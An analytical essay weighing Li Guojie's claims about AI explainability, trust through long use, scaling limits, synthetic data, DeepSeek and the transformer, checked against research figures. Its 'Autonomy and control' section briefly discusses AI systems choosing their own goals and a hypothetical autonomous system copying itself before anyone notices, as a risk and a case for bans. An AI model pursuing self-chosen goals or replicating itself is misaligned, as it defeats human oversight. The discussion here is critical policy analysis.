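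A system can be complex and still be explainable. Li observes in *AI4R* that a large aircraft has millions of parts, yet engineers understand it because they know what each part does and how air flows around the whole. By contrast, he says, understanding every neuron in the brain would still not explain consciousness. A neural network is closer to the brain in this respect. Engineers can read every parameter and repeat every calculation exactly, but individual parameters have no specified function. The features that Yuxiao Li and colleagues found in a small model are more meaningful units, but a map of topics still falls far short of explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

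The claim that fully understood systems show little intelligence also has a counterexample in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers knew exactly how it searched for moves and scored positions, although nobody could have followed the millions of positions it examined each second. Many people would now deny that Deep Blue was intelligent, perhaps only because people stop calling a technique AI once it is routine, a habit Li himself noted. This habit would make his January claim look true whatever engineers achieved.

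Li still thinks explanation is worth pursuing, and he recommends further work on the "white-box" networks of Ma Yi at the University of Hong Kong. Ma starts from the fact that only a few of the brain's neurons are active at a time. He trains networks toward similarly sparse representations, so that their design follows from a stated mathematical goal. If these networks performed as well as the best large models, they would weaken Li's claim that intelligence and full explanation are in tension. But knowing what a network's layers are for would not by itself reveal what the network had learned from its data.

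In the meantime, Li says, people really need to be able to trust a system. Finding adequate reasons for its outputs lets them predict when it will be unreliable. In the hospital drug example from the previous section, it would be enough to discover that the system treats the drug as a sign of approaching death, which takes much less than a full explanation of the network. In the 21st Century Business Herald video of July 2026, Li was still stressing the importance of trust.

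### Long use as evidence

Li is willing to use a system without a full explanation and watch what happens, as long as it cannot do great harm. He compares this to traditional Chinese medicine, which, he writes, is hard to explain but has been popular in China for thousands of years.

Long use is weak evidence that a treatment works. If 90 out of 100 patients recover from a cold within two weeks anyway, a healer who gives all of them a useless herb will see a 90% success rate. Only a comparison with similar patients who did not take the herb can show that it made no difference. Slow harm can also go unnoticed despite long use. Chinese healers used some *Aristolochia* plants for centuries, but doctors connected them with kidney failure and cancer only in the 1990s, after women at a Belgian slimming clinic fell ill.

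The same tradition also led to artemisinin, an important modern drug. Tu Youyou found a clue in a fourth-century text on treating fevers with sweet wormwood and extracted artemisinin from the plant. The text gave her a good guess, and her team's tests confirmed that the drug worked against malaria. Doctors have also prescribed drugs, including aspirin, for decades before anyone knew how they worked. Li is therefore right that people can reasonably rely on something they can't explain, but his analogy gives the wrong reason. People also can't come to trust a large model through long use, because developers replace these models within months.

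In *AI4R*, Li writes that AI weather models may not understand meteorology but can forecast more accurately than conventional simulations. Forecasters can compare every prediction with the next day's weather, so they quickly learn how often the model is wrong and under what conditions.

Such a record is much less useful for rare disasters. A system that fails once in 100 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. To get the same assurance about a failure that occurs once in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million trials under conditions similar to real use. This supports Li's distinction between small and great dangers. But it also means people have to know how much harm a system could do before they decide to watch and wait, and that is often hard to judge when no one can explain how the system works.

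Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, is more relaxed about unexplained systems. In a conversation that China Youth Daily reported in *A Dialogue on AI Innovation and the Future* (2026), he said that unexplainability need not be a disaster and could prompt people to rethink what intelligence is. He added that people hallucinate too, sometimes far worse than one would imagine. He also pointed out that aeroplanes flew before anyone fully understood aerodynamics, whereas Li credits their success to the study of aerodynamics. The Wright brothers fit both accounts, since they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel but had no complete theory.

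Wang's comparison with people is fair, but it leaves out how societies deal with human error. Hospitals check doctors' training, keep records and can dismiss a doctor who makes things up. A doctor's mistake also affects only that doctor's patients, while a model's mistake may be repeated in a thousand hospitals that use it.

### Autonomy and control

Li observes that people also want AI to act independently, because only an autonomous system can adapt to complicated surroundings. But he considers "autonomous" and "out of control" almost synonyms. Anyone who wants a truly autonomous system must give up full control, so he proposes setting boundaries for both autonomy and control instead of demanding either absolutely.

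The phrase "almost synonyms" goes too far. A delivery robot that chooses its own route is autonomous in one respect. Its owner can't predict every turn but can still set the destination and switch the robot off. Li came closer to this view in October 2025, in the table comparing human and machine rationality, which describes machine autonomy as "limited, controllable".

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that even this much control will last. When he and Wang discussed keeping AI agents under control and ensuring that they benefit people, Huang said that words like "control" and "ensure" are unrealistic. He expects people and large numbers of agents to form one complex system, held together by new kinds of agreement and cooperation. Like Wang, he notes that humans are black boxes too. But people can cooperate without understanding each other's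 brains partly because they have similar needs and can punish those who break agreements. Huang does not explain what would replace these conditions for software agents.

The two dangers in Li's October warning, a wrongly set objective and an AI that chooses its own goals, need different remedies. The test that awards 65 points to a model with 35 errors is a small example of a wrongly set objective. Training a model harder on that score would make it guess more, but people can fix this by changing the score. They cannot do this with a system that picks its own goals, since they never chose a score for it, so Li's call for legal bans is easier to justify in that case.

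Li models such bans on the controls on nuclear weapons and gene editing, but both have weaknesses as models. Making nuclear explosives takes uranium or plutonium and large plants that inspectors can find. Training a leading model also takes large, visible data centres, but once training is over, anyone with the files can copy them. Gene editing shows that a ban may take effect only after the damage is done. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, which official guidelines did not allow. A court sent him to prison the following year. The punishment may deter other scientists, but it could not undo the edit. Punishment would also come too late if an autonomous system copied itself before anyone noticed, so a ban would have to stop developers before they ran it. Li does not specify which systems he would prohibit or who would inspect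 the developers.

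## Whether scaling is reaching its limit

Li assumes in his warnings about autonomous AI that models will keep getting stronger. Yet in December 2024 he suspected that making them bigger, the usual way to strengthen them, might be reaching its limit. People often treat three claims as one: that progress will stall, that size alone will not lead to AGI, and that AGI needs a different network design from the transformer. Li has consistently held that size alone is not enough. He said in July 2026 that the transformer alone probably isn't enough either, but he never firmly predicted that progress would stall.

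### The scaling law

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and measured their average prediction error. When data and training time were plentiful, the error *L* of a network with *N* parameters closely followed

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076,

where *N*c is a constant. Ten times the parameters multiplies the error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a cut of 16%. If the error starts at 2.0, it falls to 1.68, and the typical probability that the model gives the correct next token rises from about 13.5% to 18.6%. Halving the error would take about 9,000 times the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050.

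The formula can't hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the error can't fall to zero. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) added a minimum error to the formula and showed that developers had been making networks too big for the amount of text they used. The 2020 exponents are now outdated, but the general pattern of small, predictable gains from very large increases in scale remained after the revision.

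### Li's case in December 2024

In the January 2025 paper, Li writes that the scaling law "may" have met a ceiling. He says that gains from pre-training, the text-prediction stage, were slowing. He cites no measurements for this and relies on two well-known researchers. Ilya Sutskever had said that usable new data were nearly exhausted, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saw no future in trying to reach AGI through language models.

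Li also points to the cost. He quotes estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and says most of this went on electricity. That is unlikely, since Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put energy at only 2–6% of development costs, far below chips and staff. More usefully, he reports that investors saw a $600 billion gap between AI's expected revenue and infrastructure spending, and that Chinese computing centres that mainly served companies typically used only 10–15% of their capacity.

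These points rest on the general principle that no technology advances forever in one direction. Li immediately qualifies it with the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. People have been announcing its end for many years, and some company has always found a way to extend it. He allows that large models may also keep growing for some years. The principle is hard to dispute, but it gives no indication of when they will reach their limit.

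His other qualification turned out to matter more, because developers can also increase the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time, and a program can check its answers. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, without any increase in the size of the network. So even if Li was right about pre-training, his argument was no reason to expect AI as a whole to stop improving.

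### Running out of text

Li cites a forecast by some experts that developers would use up the existing high-quality text by 2026. He suggests moving from "big data" to "good data", an idea he takes from Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at Baidu. Ng says that 50 well-designed examples can be enough to teach a network a specific task, such as spotting defective products. This helps a factory, but a general language model still needs data on many other subjects.

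Another option is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. In early 2024 Li expected it to become the main source of data. By December he was asking whether it might cause a disaster like mad cow disease, which spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. The later statement is much more wary, though the two are compatible, since people can depend on something risky.

Models trained on other models' output can lose rare words. Suppose a word appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model that has learned this exact frequency writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns the word and can't pass it on. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this kind of loss in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, where each model learned from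 the output of the one before. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, avoided the collapse by adding synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. In mathematics and programming, developers can also use a program to remove wrong answers before training. Li's comparison is therefore a good warning against recycling unchecked text, but not against synthetic data in general.

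The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), a government research institute, is more hopeful in its *Artificial Intelligence Development Report*. It cites the same forecast about 2026 but expects synthetic data to relieve the shortage. Its main example is Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, whose instruction-following version needed only about 20,000 human-labelled examples because more than 98% of the data used after pre-training was synthetic. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shortage is of the trillions of tokens needed for pre-training, not of the much smaller datasets used afterwards.

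### DeepSeek and the price of size

Li's February 2025 essay on DeepSeek is sharper. Li writes that the scaling law generalises from a few years of experience at OpenAI and other companies, and is not a scientific law like Newton's, which people have verified countless times. Li concludes that scientists should treat it as a conjecture and investors should treat it as a bet. "Conjecture" slightly understates the evidence for the formula for prediction error, which Kaplan and colleagues had measured over a wide range of sizes. But it describes well the further belief that lower prediction error will eventually produce AGI, since nobody has a formula for that.

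According to Li, steady gains in performance require exponential growth in everything that goes into a model. He says GPT-4 has about 10 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and required about 24 times as many graphics processors and 70 times as much computation. With the scaling law's 2020 exponent for computation, a 70-fold increase would cut the prediction error by about 19%. The law predicts such small gains, so they do not show that it has failed. The more important question is how long developers can keep paying for these increases.

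Li argues that exponential growth always ends, citing the speed of airliners and the clock rate of processors. Both did level off, but flying kept getting cheaper, and computers kept getting faster because engineers put several processors on one chip. The examples support Li's advice to look for other kinds of improvement more than they support a forecast that progress will stop.

He also says there are no grounds for declaring the scaling law finished, since artificial networks are still at least a hundred times less complex than the brain's connections. He thought the long delay of GPT-5 might be a sign that scaling was bringing smaller gains. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, so the delay now looks like weak evidence of that.

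Li sees DeepSeek as an example of what better engineering could do. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, but each layer divides much of its work among 256 specialised "experts" and one shared expert. The model uses only a few of these for each token, so only about 37 billion parameters, or 5.5%, are active at a time. Another change cut the memory needed for earlier parts of a text to between 5% and 13% of what other large models use. Li adds that DeepSeek built R1 on V3 by going directly to reinforcement learning, without the usual training on example answers. That describes an experimental version called R1-Zero, while R1 itself was first trained on a small set of examples.

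DeepSeek-V3 shows that a network can be large without being equally expensive to run. It does not show that size is unimportant, since it is nearly four times the size of GPT-3. Li similarly concedes that DeepSeek's success does not refute the importance of computing power, which he expects will come to be used mainly for answering questions.

Li's cheapest example, a model called s1, should be treated with more caution. A Stanford team trained it on 16 Nvidia processors in 26 minutes for less than $50, and it outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview. But the team started from a model Alibaba had already trained and taught it with the answers of a Google reasoning model. The $50 covered only the last step of a process on which Alibaba and Google had spent far more. Li mentions both models and grants that s1 may be less general than the big companies' products.

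### Progress since then

In December 2024, the month Li finished his paper, the China Academy wrote that the scaling law was still effective. It pointed out that by February 2024 a model with 2.4 billion parameters could match GPT-3, which had 175 billion in 2020. This is good evidence that AI was still advancing. But the smaller model matched GPT-3 because of better methods and data, so the example also supports Li's view that size is not everything.

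Later results leave little doubt that there was no general stall. ARC-AGI-2 is a test made of coloured-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after examples and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the puzzles. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to figures from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

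METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the figure is a weaker guide to other kinds of work. Still, it was wrong to take Li's "ceiling" to mean that models would soon stop getting better.

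Li did better on the cause of this progress. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. For comparison, Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than three times the computation of a model from two years earlier.

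This fits Li's argument for cleverer algorithms well, and Kaplan has no obvious reason to play down scaling. However, he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, so a company may need more processors even if its final training runs hardly grow. Kaplan's figures also cover only Anthropic's models.

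### A new model of computation

In both *The Intelligent Era Calls for New Research Methods* and *Big Data and Computing Models*, Li credits AI's success mainly to a change in the model of computation, the abstract description of how a machine turns input into output. The classic model is the Turing machine of 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. The neural network is almost as old, and Li says the two models were rivals for decades.

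Li's own account of the history makes this contrast less clear. In January 2025 he wrote that earlier neural networks disappointed because they had too few parameters, and that the miracle came only when developers raised the number to hundreds of billions or more. In the 2024 paper on research methods, he suggests that networks may be close to a threshold of complexity beyond which they can handle difficult problems. Reaching such a threshold requires larger networks, which need more computing power. The change of model was necessary, but it happened in the 1940s and was not enough until hardware became powerful enough to support networks of sufficient size.

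In January 2025, Li went further and argued that machine learning as a whole is no longer Turing computation. His first reason is that a learning system improves, while a Turing machine's ability is constant. He adds that a Turing machine must have its whole input before it starts, whereas a learning system keeps receiving new data that change the function it computes. He grants that each individual step on a digital computer is still Turing computation.

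A simple program can predict tomorrow's temperature with a single number *w*. After each new reading *x*, it replaces *w* with *w* + 0.1(*x* − *w*). If *w* is 20 and the reading is 30, *w* becomes 21. The predictions change with experience, but the rule for changing them stays the same, and a Turing machine given the starting value and the full list of readings would end up with the same *w*. Training a large model works the same way, with billions of numbers instead of one. In 1950, Turing himself discussed how a machine with fixed rules could learn, and explained that learning changes only its less basic, temporary rules.

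The most useful reading of "beyond Turing" is Li's familiar point that data replace a programmer's rules. The phrase cannot mean that large models solve problems no Turing machine could solve. It might mean that they keep exchanging information with their surroundings instead of producing one answer and stopping, but this is equally true of a web server. Li mentions that some scholars speak of a "data-driven Turing computation model", which is a better name because it doesn't suggest that large models go beyond Turing's theory. Replacing rules with data is an important change in how people build software, but it doesn't help anyone judge when scaling will stop improving models.

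### How general is general?

Li advises people not to agonise over what AGI is or when it will arrive. In his view, generality in science and technology is always relative to some conditions or range. He lists several things the term could mean:

- solving every problem that people can solve
- solving every problem that some model, such as a Turing machine, can describe
- accepting every problem within the range of what the system perceives, and trying to solve it

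A chatbot that attempts any question in any language already comes close to the last of these, even if many of its answers are poor, but it may fall well short of solving everything people can solve. Li concludes that general intelligence will come gradually, not through a single invention. A system that people use widely within one industry already has a degree of generality, and he thinks adapting models to industries is the more urgent task.

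In the DeepSeek essay, Li adds that many people call a system general only if it copes with situations its designers did not foresee. He also says that OpenAI builds a general model first and then derives specialised ones from it, while DeepSeek combines specialised abilities into a general one. This contrast is doubtful, because DeepSeek trained the "experts" inside V3 together as parts of a single network, and the China Academy lists models from Google, Alibaba and France's Mistral with the same design. Li leaves the choice between the two routes to history and suspects that they may merge.

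### Whether the transformer is enough

Li's July 2026 judgement that the transformer alone is unlikely to produce "real" AGI is surprisingly definite given this background. If generality is a matter of degree, it isn't clear what would count as "real" AGI, and the caption in the 21st Century Business Herald includes no reasons for his judgement.

Two known weaknesses of the transformer could support Li's argument. First, the network compares each token with the ones before it to determine which are relevant. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million such pairs and a text of 2,000 tokens has about two million, so long texts require a lot of computation. Second, developers normally fix the parameters after training, so a model can use whatever is in its current text but does not permanently learn from its work as an employee would.

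The strength of Li's claim depends on what he means by "alone". Leading systems already add reinforcement learning, search tools, programs that check answers, and multiple copies that work together. If these count as additions, Li's judgement is probably true but not very informative. If he means that the transformer itself must be replaced, he is making a much bolder claim with less support. The China Academy found in 2024 that no other basic design surpassed the transformer overall, because designs that improved one thing usually made another worse. It did note that other networks had succeeded outside language, such as GraphCast in weather forecasting and GNoME in materials science.

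Many Chinese scientists share at least the milder doubt. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, collects their statements but does not discuss Li. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, thinks scaling can still go much further but does not guarantee AGI, and that models also need to be embodied in the world. Huang Tiejun also expects scaling to continue, but wants systems to process input from several senses in real time. Xu Bo and Pu Muming of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggest that learning methods closer to the brain's could improve or even replace backpropagation.

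Hannas and colleagues also searched for research papers and picked out 24 as examples of Chinese work on the models' shortcomings. These papers show that the doubts are serious enough to guide research, but not how common they are, because Hannas and colleagues were looking for papers that raised them. Some of the technical evidence is also out of date. To show that models struggle with unfamiliar tasks, Hannas and colleagues cite an earlier version of the ARC test, on which people averaged 80% and the best systems about 30%.

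Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is much more hostile to large models than Li. He has compared their achievements to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. In a speech published in July 2026, Zhu (2026) calls a language model a statistical pattern-matching tool without real understanding, and treats the scaling law as a story that companies use to attract investment. He attacks the promise that AGI will emerge by itself from more data, parameters and processors, a claim that goes beyond Kaplan's formula. Zhu believes intelligence comes from within, from values that drive a system to explore, and he founded his institute to pursue this alternative.

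Zhu and Li agree more about politics. In a January 2025 interview summarised in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu said that the United States had undermined other countries' confidence by presenting data, computing power and chips as insurmountable barriers. He wanted China to explore several paths at once, including "small data". In his DeepSeek essay, Li likewise attacks the American belief that controlling the sale of processors will secure dominance in AI. American export controls limit the chips China can buy, so China would benefit if raw computing power mattered less. That is a reason to check both men's arguments carefully, though Kaplan, who works for an American company, now says something similar about algorithms. But Li also said in January 2025 that solving the shortage of computing power was a precondition for progress.

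Huang goes further in remarks reported by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, than he does in the CSET report. He says future AI will need to optimise or even transform its present structure, and to train on more realistic experience of its surroundings. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, spoke in Shanghai in July 2026 without dwelling on such limits. *A Well-Known Academician Sounds a Warning* (China News Weekly, 2026) reports that he expects AI in five years to be completely different from today's, and thinks research will become harder for people because AI keeps raising the standard. His forecast would be compatible with either a new design or a better transformer.

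The strongest evidence for a new design would be that it kept improving on a broad range of tasks where transformer-based systems had stopped. Current systems are still improving on the puzzles and software tasks that ARC Prize and METR use. But those tests do not require a robot to work in an unfamiliar kitchen or a system to learn a job over several months, and Tang and Huang expect today's models to fall short in dealing with the physical world.
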